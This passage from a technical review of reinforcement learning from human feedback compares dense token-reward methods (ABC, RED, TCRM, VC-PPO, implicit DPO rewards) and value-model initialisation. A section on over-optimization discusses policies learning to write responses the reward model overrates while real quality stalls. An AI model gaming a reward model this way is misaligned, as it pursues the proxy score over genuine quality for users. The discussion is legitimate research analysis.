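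Other results also suggest that it matters which tokens get the reward. SCAR beat the even split on all three of its tasks. On film reviews, ABC, which uses the reward model's attention weights, did clearly better than sparse training, while ABC-D, which uses the policy's, earned about the same reward as sparse training. In experiments by Wu and colleagues with a process reward model, splitting the reward within each step produced more than half of the gain. Dense rewards may be enough to prevent training failures on long responses, but larger improvements seem to depend on where the reward is placed.

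### Larger models and other tests of RED

The developers' own experiments with ABC and RED used models of at most 8 billion parameters. Chan and colleagues describe their dialogue task as a proof of concept, not evidence that ABC would work at industrial scale. Li and colleagues ran a single round of reinforcement learning, and they expect difficulty with mathematics and programming because RED doesn't reward reasoning steps accurately.

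RED did worse than plain GRPO on a larger, 14-billion-parameter model, but Hu and colleagues ran that test with an algorithm that RED's developers didn't use. The test therefore doesn't refute the developers' PPO results, but it does show that RED's advantage doesn't always carry over to other training set-ups.

### Over-optimization

A policy can learn to write responses that the reward model overrates. The score then keeps rising while their real quality stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimization. A method that raises the score more efficiently could lead to over-optimization sooner.

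Chan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They saw no more over-optimization with ABC than with the sparse reward, but say they did not explore the question fully. They suggest combining several reward models, so that the policy can't exploit the errors of just one. The higher reward with ABC at the same KL divergence doesn't show whether ABC causes more over-optimization, because that reward comes from the same reward model used to train the policy.

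RED's policy moved further from its starting point. Its KL divergence on Nectar rose sharply early in training and then leveled off. Models with higher rewards generally had higher KL divergence, but they also tended to have higher GPT-4 win rates, which is evidence against severe over-optimization. Measures of diversity and coherence hardly changed.

With LLaMA3 on Nectar, RED raised the reward by 1.66 points over sparse PPO, but the share of losses against the starting model rose from 25.5% to 31.5%. This may be a sign of over-optimization. It could also be chance, given the number of comparisons, and RED won GPT-4's direct comparison of the two trained models.

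In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the models were asked who was the first king of Belgium. The model trained with sparse PPO denied that Belgium had a king. The RED model correctly named Leopold I, but it also said that he led the Allied forces in 1815 and that his reign was divided into an "Old Leopold" and a "New Leopold", both of which are false. Li and colleagues present this answer as an improvement, and it does answer the question better, but a reward model that favors detail could still give a high score to the false parts.

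Neither paper reports the stronger test of training policies with sparse and dense rewards well past the point where quality stops improving, and having an independent judge compare the policies at equal KL divergence along the way.

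## What happens when PPO's value model starts as a copy of the reward model?

PPO's first updates then depend on the reward model's scores for partial responses, although these scores are used as value estimates and aren't called rewards. Starting this way has usually helped with responses of up to about a thousand tokens. In long mathematical reasoning, however, it was followed by a collapse in which the policy stopped reasoning. ByteDance developers prevented this by training the value model before the policy.

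### A hidden use of prefix scores

If the value model also copies the reward model's scalar head, its first predictions are the prefix scores. The KL penalties are zero while the policy still matches the reference model, so PPO's first one-step errors are the changes in prefix score from one token to the next. These changes are RED's token rewards, so the first update of ordinary PPO is the same as the first update of RED with a value model that predicts zero everywhere. PPO's training then gradually changes the copy, whereas RED keeps adding the frozen prefix score.

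### Where the practice comes from

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI used separate networks for the policy and the value model. Earlier work had used one network for both, so updates to the value model could damage the policy early in training. Separate networks led to a higher reward and made it possible to start the value model as a copy of the reward model. OpenAI also started InstructGPT's value model from a reward model in 2022, using a 6-billion-parameter value model for policies of every size. It had tried 175-billion-parameter reward models, but their training was less stable, which made them a worse starting point.

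*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* recommends starting the value model as a copy of the reward model because this can greatly improve the first updates and keep the policy closer to its starting point. It also notes that the copied value model's predictions before the end token are mostly negative at first, but doesn't treat this as a problem. The summaries in its experiments had at most 53 tokens.

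Starting the value model from the reward model was common but not universal. Ivison and colleagues compared their PPO code with that of five earlier projects and found that only one of the five, AlpacaFarm, did this. Other projects started from the supervised or base language model and added a new output layer.

Direct comparisons mostly favor starting the value model from the reward model. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) compared this with starting from the supervised model. The value model started from the reward model had a higher loss for the first few iterations but a lower loss after about 20, and the policy trained with it earned more reward. The developers suggest that the early loss is high because scoring responses differs from predicting values. Their recipe discards the reward model's scalar head and trains the value model for 50 iterations before updating the policy,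 so the policy never learns from the reward model's original prefix scores.

*Tulu 3* (2024), another open training recipe, compared starting the value model from a general reward model with starting it from the language model itself. The experiment used grade-school mathematics, rewarded only correct answers, and limited responses to 1,024 tokens. Starting from the reward model gave better results on the mathematics test and on the average of all tests. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that the starting point affected stability early in training but hardly changed the final result.

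### Collapse on long reasoning

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the standard recipe on competition mathematics. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B using a program that gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. As soon as training began, the responses became much shorter and accuracy fell on the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

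The program checked only the answer, so its scoring did not favor short responses. Yuan and colleagues therefore looked at the value model and found lower predictions and higher advantages at earlier positions. They trace this to the reward model's training, which constrains the score only at the end token. They argue that earlier prefixes get lower scores because they are less complete. The same pattern appeared in the token scores of the Reddit summary discussed earlier.

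For example, take a five-token response with a final reward of 0, and suppose that the true expected reward is also 0 at every prefix. Every advantage should then be zero. But suppose the copied value model predicts −1.0 before the first token and its prediction rises by 0.2 with each token:

| Token | Prediction before the token | One-step error | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Correct advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
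| 1 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 |

Each advantage adds up the later errors, so the first token gets the most undeserved credit.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the policy learns to favor early tokens and so writes shorter responses. That conclusion needs more explanation, because overestimating the advantage of every possible next token by the same amount does not change the policy update on average. The harm must come from errors that differ between tokens, and the advantage formula suggests that the end token matters most.

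Suppose the policy is partway through a solution, and the value model's prediction rises steadily from −3 to −1 over the next 1,000 tokens. If the policy stops now, its answer is wrong and the reward is −1. If it writes those 1,000 tokens, it has a 40% chance of being correct, so the expected reward is −0.2, which is 0.8 better than stopping.

| Choice | Expected reward | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
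|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | −1.0 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| Continue | −0.2 | 0.04 | 2.8 |

Stopping immediately replaces the low prediction with the actual reward, so the end token gets credit for the full 2-point difference. A token that continues the solution gets credit for only about the next 20 steps of the prediction's slow rise, and almost none for the final reward. PPO therefore trains the model to stop, even though the answer is wrong. At $\lambda = 1$, the prediction error is the same for both choices, and PPO favors continuing.

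This could also explain why starting the value model as a copy of the reward model did little harm in earlier work, where responses were shorter, so the final reward had more weight in the advantages.

### Training the value model first

The remedy from Yuan and colleagues, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), begins by pretraining the value model. A frozen policy generates responses, and the value model learns to predict the rewards they receive. Once its predictions stop improving, the real training run starts with this value model.

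During value pretraining, the loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the quick phase as the value model adjusting to the range of the rewards, and the slow phase as learning which tokens help. The slow phase seems to matter, since after 100 steps of policy training, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suggest that the value model pretrained for 150 steps overfitted.

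VC-PPO also uses a different $\lambda$ for the value model than for the policy. Many PPO implementations use the same $\lambda$ for both, and train the value model on a blend of the actual reward and its own predictions for later prefixes. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the target for an early prefix in a long response contains almost none of the actual reward, so the value model keeps training on its own errors. VC-PPO sets the value model's $\lambda$ to 1, which makes the actual reward the target at every prefix, and keeps the policy's $\lambda$ below 1 to reduce noise.

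Yuan and colleagues justify this by arguing that any value function can be used without biasing the policy's updates. As the earlier analysis of RED showed, that is true only at $\lambda = 1$. It can't be true in general, because a bad starting point did bias the updates.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) extended the method a month later and tested what happens without value pretraining, a case missing from the first paper's results table. The next table gives AIME accuracy in percent. Its two columns come from different training set-ups, so results are comparable only within a column.

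| Method | VC-PPO experiments | VAPO experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Full method without value pretraining | not reported | 11 |
| Full method without separate λ values | 29.4 | 33 |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 47 |

Without value pretraining, VAPO collapsed the same way ordinary PPO did, even with all its other improvements. One of these improvements raises the policy's $\lambda$ for longer responses, to 0.98 at 1,000 tokens and 0.998 at 10,000. Removing it lowered accuracy from 60% to 45%, which fits the idea that training works less well on long responses when the updates depend too heavily on the value model's predictions.

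Setting $\lambda$ to 1 for the policy as well should remove the bias without pretraining, but it makes the updates noisier. With a pretrained value model, VC-PPO solved 29.4% of AIME problems at $\lambda = 1$ for the policy, compared with 41.3% at 0.95 and 41.9% at 0.99. Neither paper reports a run at $\lambda = 1$ without pretraining, which would test whether the biased predictions alone caused the collapse.

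VC-PPO's advantage over GRPO was also limited to its main training task. With the maximum response length doubled, VC-PPO solved 48.8% of AIME problems and GRPO solved 38.9%. The two methods scored within a point of each other on science questions and programming problems.

### Is the reward model a bad starting point?

The VAPO results strongly support value pretraining, but they aren't independent confirmation, because the same ByteDance group produced both papers. Each tested only value models that started from a reward model, including VAPO's, which is then trained for 50 steps. A value model with a new, random output layer would also make poor predictions at first, and in the InternLM2 and Tulu 3 comparisons the reward model was the better start. The ByteDance results therefore show the danger of relying on an untrained value model over long responses, but they don't give developers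 a reason to avoid starting from a reward model.

Later papers disagree about whether pretraining the value model is generally worthwhile. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* reports that a value model copied from an ordinary reward model takes 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate and can mislead the policy until then. But freezing the policy for 25 steps while the value model trained gave significantly worse results than training both from the beginning. That experiment used a reward model's scores as the reward, so the copied predictions at least started on the right scale. The paper's preferred solution is to copy the value model from a reward model trained to score prefixes.

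A value model can become useful even if its first predictions are very bad. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained a value model with PPO on mathematical reasoning, and the model's explained variance rose from −32 to about 0.55 over 800 steps. This measure is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a constant guess, so at the start the variance of the errors was 33 times that of the rewards. By step 200, the model ranked a correct response above an incorrect one 91% of the time.

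### The same drift in token rewards

If prefix scores rise with position, RED's differences are positive on average. For example, if scores typically climb from −5 to 1 over 300 tokens, each token gets an average reward of 0.02 just for extending the response. This upward drift is small compared with the usual jumps of 1 to 3 points between tokens, but it is consistent, while the jumps go in both directions. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the drift adds about 0.4 to the advantage of most tokens until the value model learns to expect it. If a response ended early and its final score were still near 1, the end token would get most of the 6-point rise at once.

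The value model can learn to cancel this drift, as it can other errors in the prefix scores, and a smooth trend with position should be much easier to learn than the irregular jumps. In RED, the value model has to keep cancelling the drift throughout training, whereas in ordinary PPO the drift disappears as the copied value model learns.

Using RED's rewards while also starting the value model as a copy of the reward model would make the problem worse, because the prefix scores would be counted twice. The combined prediction, which is the prefix score plus the value model's output, would begin at $2f(s)$, so the drift in the first advantages would double for every token before the last. Starting the value model's outputs near zero avoids the doubling.

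Much recent training uses methods without a value model, such as RLOO and GRPO. *PS-PPO* (2026) also lists Dr. GRPO and DAPO, two variants of GRPO, among these methods. Some researchers are trying to bring value models back. For example, *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) pretrains one that writes out its reasoning before predicting a value.

GRPO and similar methods have no value model to initialize or to learn the drift in RED's rewards. If the software uses the token rewards individually and gives more weight to nearby ones, as PPO does at $\lambda = 0.95$, the preference for stopping early can return with nothing to correct it.

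## Can a reward model be trained so that its prefix scores are meaningful?

Training can make a reward model's prefix scores largely meaningful. Adding terms to the training loss has raised middle-token accuracy from near chance to between 74% and 89% in reward models with at least 4 billion parameters. These models were trained on the usual preferences between whole responses, and their accuracy on complete responses hardly changed. But the prefix scores are only approximate, and few experiments have used them as token rewards.

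### Giving every prefix its response's label

The simplest change is to compare the two responses at every length as well as at the end. Rashid and colleagues, who proved that ordinary training can leave prefix scores arbitrary, propose this as the remedy. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss at length $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{w,\le t}) - r(x, y_{l,\le t})\big)$$

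Each prefix gets the label of the full response it comes from. Scoring every pair at every length would take a lot of compute, so the reward model is trained on a random sample of prefixes.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the gap between two prefix scores becomes the log odds that a response beginning with one prefix beats a response beginning with the other:

$$\sigma\big(r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y'_{\le t})\big) = P\big(y \succ y' \mid x, y_{\le t}, y'_{\le t}\big)$$

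A prefix score trained on comparisons differs from the expected final score. Suppose one opening always leads to a score of 2.0, and another leads to 6.0 or −6.0 with equal probability. Their expected final scores differ by 2.0, but the first opening wins only about 51% of comparisons, so their trained prefix scores would differ by only 0.04.

The loss also barely constrains how scores at different lengths relate. Until one response ends, it compares only prefixes of equal length, so a constant added to every score at token 40 cancels. The constant doesn't affect reward-guided decoding, which compares candidate tokens for the same position, but in RED it would appear in the reward for the 40th token of every response.

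The inherited labels are noisy early in a response. If the data contain "It is Canberra" as the preferred answer and "The capital is Sydney" as the rejected one, the loss at the first token trains the model to score "It" above "The", even though the first word had nothing to do with the preference. Such errors would average out over many responses to the same prompt, but *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) points out that preference datasets typically contain only one or a few continuations of each prefix. The model must instead average over similar prefixes from other prompts.

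Even so, the new loss improved reward-guided decoding. When decoding always took the top-scoring token, summaries averaged a reward of 2.06 with the model trained on prefixes and 1.57 with the ordinary reward model. With sampling, the prefix-trained model reached 2.36, close to PPO's 2.41. On dialogue, the new loss gave no gain without sampling and a small one with it, from −0.97 to −0.88. Rashid and colleagues did not use the prefix scores in reinforcement learning.

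*From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SP-PRM, a method that tries to remove the misleading labels. It also cuts preference pairs into prefixes, but then scores the prefixes with a larger, ordinary reward model. SP-PRM discards a pair if the scores contradict the inherited label, and gives the remaining pairs more weight when the gap between their scores is wider. A gap of 2 points gets a weight of about 2.7, and a gap of 4 points gets about 11.

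This filter relies on an ordinary reward model's prefix scores, which are doubtful. Xie and colleagues justify it by reporting that such models agreed with GPT-4's and DeepSeek-V3's preferences about prefixes more than 65% of the time. The filter still helped when the trained model guided text generation. In one search method that extends a response in chunks, GPT-4 judged Llama-3.2-3B's guided output equal to or better than its unguided output in 68.0% of comparisons when an ordinary reward model guided it, 74.3% with SP-PRM and 64.7% with SP-PRM minus the filter. Across twelve combinations of language model and search method, the unfiltered version did worse than the ordinary reward model in eleven. This conflicts with the gains that Rashid and colleagues found from unfiltered labels, possibly because the two groups used different models and search methods.

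SP-PRM's scores still agreed only moderately with the labels. On HH-RLHF, ordinary reward models ranked 50-token prefixes in the same order as the complete responses about 60% of the time, and SP-PRM's training raised this to about 65%. That is better than it looks, because the labels in this dataset are hard to predict even from complete responses. In a separate experiment, an ordinary Llama model's scores at the final token matched the labels only 72% of the time.

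### Training every prefix to predict the final score

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, by Alex Nikulkov of Meta, avoids inherited labels. Its method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), keeps the Bradley-Terry loss at the end token and adds two penalties that push each prefix score towards the final one. With $f_t$ for the prefix score after token $t$, the lookahead penalty is

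$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LA}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big(f_t - \text{sg}[f_T]\big)^2$$

and the smoothness penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SM}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big(f_t - \text{sg}[f_{t+1}]\big)^2$$

The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, means that the score in brackets is treated as a fixed number during training. Each penalty therefore moves only the earlier score, towards the later one. The full loss adds both penalties for both responses, with a weight of 0.01 on lookahead and 0.1 on smoothness.

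The lookahead penalty is smallest when the prefix score equals the expected final score. A prefix has a single score, but the responses that begin with it finish with different ones. For a given prefix, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_T - f_t)^2\big] = \text{Var}(f_T) + \big(\mathbb{E}[f_T] - f_t\big)^2$$

The variance doesn't depend on $f_t$, and the other part is zero when $f_t = \mathbb{E}[f_T]$. Suppose 60% of the responses that begin with "It is" end in "Canberra" and score 2.0, while the rest end in "Sydney" and score −2.0. The best score for the prefix "It is" would then be the mean final score, 0.4.

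The smoothness penalty reaches the same result one token at a time. $f_{T-1}$ becomes the average of the final scores that can follow it, $f_{T-2}$ becomes the average of the possible values of $f_{T-1}$, and so on back to the first token. The score at every prefix is therefore the expected final score. This depends on the stop-gradient, because minimizing all the squared differences together would instead put each score halfway between the previous score and the expected next one.

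These penalties match the two standard ways to train a value model when the whole reward arrives at the end. The lookahead penalty resembles Monte Carlo learning, which fits each prediction to the reward the response actually received. The smoothness penalty resembles temporal-difference learning, which fits each prediction to the next one. As with PPO's advantage estimates, the Monte Carlo approach is noisier, while the temporal-difference approach passes on errors in later predictions. A TCRM model therefore learns much like PPO's value model, except that its continuations come from the preference dataset and its target is its own final score.

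### Results on prefixes and complete responses

TCRM raised middle-token accuracy from 51.1% to 84.7% with Llama 3.1 8B and from 60.1% to 88.9% with Qwen3 32B, but only from 52.3% to 57.6% with Qwen3 1.7B. At every size, accuracy at the final token stayed within 0.6 points of the ordinary model's. In the Llama model, the typical change in score from one token to the next fell from 3.0 points to about 0.2, so RED's token rewards would no longer be as large as the gap between a good answer and a bad one.

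The weights on the penalties need care. The table shows what happened when Nikulkov trained Llama 3.1 8B with different penalties and weights.

| Penalty | Weight | Final-token accuracy | Middle-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 92.6% | 53.4% |
| Smoothness only | 0.1 | 92.4% | 61.1% |
| Smoothness only | 3 | 91.5% | 82.1% |
| Smoothness only | 10 | 87.3% | 76.7% |
| Lookahead only | 0.01 | 92.7% | 77.9% |
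| Lookahead only | 0.1 | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| Lookahead only | 1 | 72.8% | 68.4% |
| Both | 0.1 and 0.01 | 92.5% | 84.7% |

A high penalty weight makes the final score worse, and eventually the prefix scores too, since they can be no better than the score they predict. The two penalties worked better together at low weights than either did alone. Nikulkov states that removing the stop-gradient from the lookahead penalty makes final-token accuracy fall faster, but the printed results mostly show the opposite. At a weight of 1, accuracy was 83.8% without the stop-gradient and 72.8% with it.

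On RewardBench 2, a separate test of complete responses, TCRM scored 0.8 to 5.8 points higher than the ordinary model with Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 1.1 points lower with Qwen3 14B.

In one example, the prompt asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the response gives 10 instead of 8. The ordinary model's score jumps around throughout. TCRM's score drops sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovers as the correct numbers follow. In another response, which gives all ten numbers correctly, the score falls when the list continues past the tenth.

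In an example much like the Canberra one, a TCRM model based on Qwen3 32B scored answers to a question about the capital of Italy. For "It is Rome", the score fell during "It is" and rose sharply at "Rome". Nikulkov interprets the fall as a preference for direct answers, which fits the fact that "Rome" alone scored highest of the complete answers. RED would therefore give most of the credit to the word that answers the question.

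A TCRM model trained on mathematics beat ABC on ProcessBench, with an average F1 score of 44.9, the highest among the methods without step labels. The 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels scored far higher, at 78.3, but size explains little of that gap, because a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 73.5. Some other models trained on step labels did worse than the TCRM model, including two 8-billion-parameter Llama models that scored below 30.

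### TCRM as PPO's value model

Nikulkov then trained Llama 3.1 8B with PPO, using TCRM both for the final reward and as the value model. One version fine-tuned the value model as usual, another kept it frozen, and a third trained only a small adapter on top of it. In the frozen version, one network supplied both the reward and the value predictions. This cut peak memory per processor by 27%, from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes, and the time per training step by 19%, from 66.4 to 54.1 seconds. The adapter version saved as much memory but took 2% longer per step than ordinary PPO.

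The resulting policies were no better than those from ordinary PPO. Responses from the frozen version and ordinary PPO scored about the same on a separate reward model, although the frozen version reached that score with 26% less KL divergence from the starting model. Gemini 3 Pro compared the adapter version with ordinary PPO on 1,000 prompts, judging each pair in both orders. It chose the adapter version in 33.7% of cases and ordinary PPO in 34.3%, and the rest were ties or depended on the order. This comparison did not include the frozen version, which saved the most compute.

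These runs used prefix scores as value predictions, and none used the differences between scores as token rewards. They also set $\lambda$ to 1, where even meaningless value predictions would only have made training noisier. So the runs provide little evidence about whether TCRM rewards the right tokens.

With a frozen value model and $\lambda = 1$, the advantage of token $t$ is $f_T - f_{t-1}$. RED would produce the same reward-to-go from these scores, so PPO would make the same updates with RED's rewards and no value model. The result therefore suggests that coherent prefix scores can replace a learned value model with little loss in quality. Testing whether they also improve credit assignment would require runs with $\lambda$ below 1.

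### Blending later predictions with the final label

Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, had already combined Monte Carlo and temporal-difference targets for a different task, predicting the label of a text from its opening. In their method, TC-λ, the target for the prediction after token $t$ is

$$z_t = \lambda^{T-t}\, y + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{k-1}\, p_{t+k}$$

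Here $y$ is the final label and $p_{t+k}$ is the model's own prediction $k$ tokens later, held fixed. At $\lambda = 1$, every prefix has the final label as its target. At $\lambda = 0$, every prefix before the last has the next prediction as its target. That prediction is less noisy than the label because it doesn't depend on how the rest of the text turned out.

Maystre and colleagues prove that learning from the next prediction can greatly reduce the data needed. In their example, sequences pass through layers of $W$ shared states, and this method makes the squared error $W$ times smaller because sequences that pass through the same state share information. Text has no such shared states, because each prefix can be reached in only one way, so any benefit for language has to come from the network treating similar prefixes alike.

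Experiments suggest that training with TC-λ makes prefix scores meaningful. On one set of medical abstracts, a model trained directly on the final label had to be about ten times larger to match TC-λ. On grade-school mathematics problems, a TC-λ model with half a billion parameters ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one almost 70% of the time after 8 tokens. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the solutions after 10 tokens reduced the tokens needed for a given accuracy by 23% to 33%.

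Nikulkov adapted TC-λ to preference data by adding a squared-error version to the Bradley-Terry loss, with $\lambda = 0.95$. This method raised middle-token accuracy less than TCRM did at all six model sizes tested with both. One likely reason is that $\lambda = 0.95$ gives an average lookahead of only about 20 tokens, whereas TCRM's lookahead penalty compares every prefix's score directly with the final score.

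### Rewards from a language model's own probabilities

Another approach replaces the scalar head with a ratio of probabilities. For a language model $\pi_\phi$ trained with DPO, the reward for a response is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

The reward is a sum over tokens from the start, so each term can serve as a token reward, which researchers call an implicit reward. *From r to Q* (2024) gave an early example using a summary altered to name a higher-level job and a higher salary. The trained model's token rewards picked out the incorrect words.

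Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, a different group from the developers of VC-PPO, work out what the sum over a prefix means. If $q_t$ is the sum of the first $t$ token rewards, then

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \mid x, y_{\le t}\big]$$

This follows because the probabilities that $\pi_\phi$ gives to all possible continuations add up to 1. Unlike a model with a scalar head, this kind of model therefore can't have arbitrary prefix scores once the rewards of all complete responses are fixed.

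Yuan and colleagues call $q_t$ an exact expectation of the final reward, but it is an exponential average, which lies between the ordinary average and the maximum. With their setting of $\beta = 0.05$, a prefix that leads equally often to rewards of 1 and −1 would score 0.97, although its average reward is 0. The formula holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. It guarantees that the scores are consistent with one another, but their accuracy depends on training.

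Training on correct and incorrect mathematical solutions gave useful scores. Yuan and colleagues trained an implicit model with DPO and used its scores to choose among several solutions to each problem. The chosen solutions were correct 50.4% of the time on average. Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by generating many continuations from it, reached 47.8% in the same test. With a different training loss, the implicit model reached 48.4% using about one thirty-ninth of Math-Shepherd's compute. On ProcessBench, the DPO version scored 43.2, slightly below TCRM's 44.9.

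In Nikulkov's experiments on general preferences, implicit rewards were more accurate on prefixes in small models but less accurate on complete responses at every model size. Each cell gives the accuracy at the middle token, then at the final token.

| Base model | Ordinary | TC-λ | Implicit (DPO) | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% / 83.9% | 52.6% / 84.0% | 73.6% / 78.2% | 63.5% / 84.2% |
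| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% / 86.5% | 54.9% / 86.5% | 75.3% / 79.8% | 57.6% / 86.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4% / 90.3% | 64.5% / 89.7% | 78.0% / 83.3% | 78.1% / 89.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% / 90.3% | 62.0% / 90.0% | 77.8% / 83.0% | 74.3% / 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% / 92.6% | 71.7% / 92.3% | 79.8% / 84.4% | 84.7% / 92.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1% / 93.2% | 86.3% / 92.5% | 79.7% / 83.4% | 88.7% / 93.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% / 93.5% | not tested | 78.3% / 82.6% | 88.9% / 93.6% |

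Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, offer an explanation for the weaker final scores. They found that implicit models rely more on superficial features of the tokens than scalar-head models do, although both can use the same data, loss and base network. This makes implicit models generalize worse, especially when the wording changes. That would be a problem in reinforcement learning, where the policy's wording changes throughout the run.

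The individual token rewards are also unstable. *Se-DPO* (2026) found that the tokens with the largest rewards at earlier checkpoints overlapped only partly with those at the end of training, even as the overall ranking settled. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) similarly argues that splitting a single outcome among so many tokens produces a high-variance signal.

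### Sentence rewards in reinforcement learning

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* did use trained intermediate scores as rewards. Its reward model places a special marker at the end of each sentence. The reward for sentence $i$ is the score at its marker minus the score at the previous one, and the score for the response is a weighted sum:

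$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\,\big(f_i - f_{i-1}\big)$$

If the weights were equal, the intermediate scores would cancel and leave an ordinary reward model, so the method learns the weights with an attention layer. The scores at sentence ends then affect the Bradley-Terry loss. But the loss constrains only the weighted total for each response, and nothing requires a sentence-end score to equal the expected final score.

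This model ranked 80.7% of RewardBench pairs correctly, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same data. The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B with REINFORCE++, an algorithm without a value model, and had DeepSeek-V3 judge the results. The table shows how often the policy trained on sentence rewards won.

| Opponent | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
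| Policy before reinforcement learning | 79.1% | 62.0% |
| Ordinary reward model, one final reward | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Ordinary reward model, differenced at sentence ends | 76.5% | 59.5% |
| Sentence-level model, one final reward | 55.8% | 53.4% |

Training the intermediate scores clearly mattered. When the per-token rewards were differences between an ordinary reward model's prefix scores, the resulting policy lost almost as often as the untrained one. RED also did badly in the GRPO experiment by Hu and colleagues, and neither experiment had a value model to cancel the noise in the prefix scores. Trained intermediate scores had a much smaller advantage over a single final reward, and when that reward came from an ordinary model, the advantage nearly disappeared after correcting for length.

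The weights $w_i$ also depend on the whole response, because the attention layer compares each sentence with the finished text. The rewards are therefore not potential-based shaping, and as with ABC, the reward-to-go can be higher for a worse response.

### Why trained scores are still approximate

TCRM learns expected scores from the responses in its preference dataset, so its prefix scores go out of date as the policy changes. Suppose that after training the policy completes "It is" with "Canberra" 99% of the time, up from the 60% in the data. The true expected score is now 1.96, but a frozen reward model still gives the prefix 0.4. RED would keep giving "Canberra" a reward of 1.6, although the token now raises the expected score by only 0.04.

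A value model trained during the run can correct this. Nikulkov's frozen version had no such correction but still performed well, though the policy in that run stayed relatively close to its starting point. Tests on other datasets give a rough idea of what happens when the policy moves further away. A TCRM model trained on Skywork had a middle-token accuracy of 84.6% on Skywork, 71.1% on UltraFeedback and 58.0% on HH-RLHF. Its final-token accuracy on the same datasets was 92.1%, 75.4% and 62.6%, so the prefix scores transferred about as well as the final scores.

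The scores are not exact expectations even on the dataset's own responses. Nikulkov measured the gap between each prefix score and the final score at every point in the response. The gap shrank steadily as more of the text became visible. Early scores were below the final score for preferred responses and above it for rejected ones. Both patterns are expected, since nobody can tell from the first words which response will be preferred.

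TCRM's scores failed another check. If a score uses all the information in a prefix, the remaining error should be uncorrelated with the score. In TCRM the correlation was positive, so prefixes with high scores tended to finish even higher and those with low scores even lower. The scores therefore move towards the final result later than the text justifies. Under RED, a word that settles the answer would get only part of the credit, and the tokens after it would get the rest.
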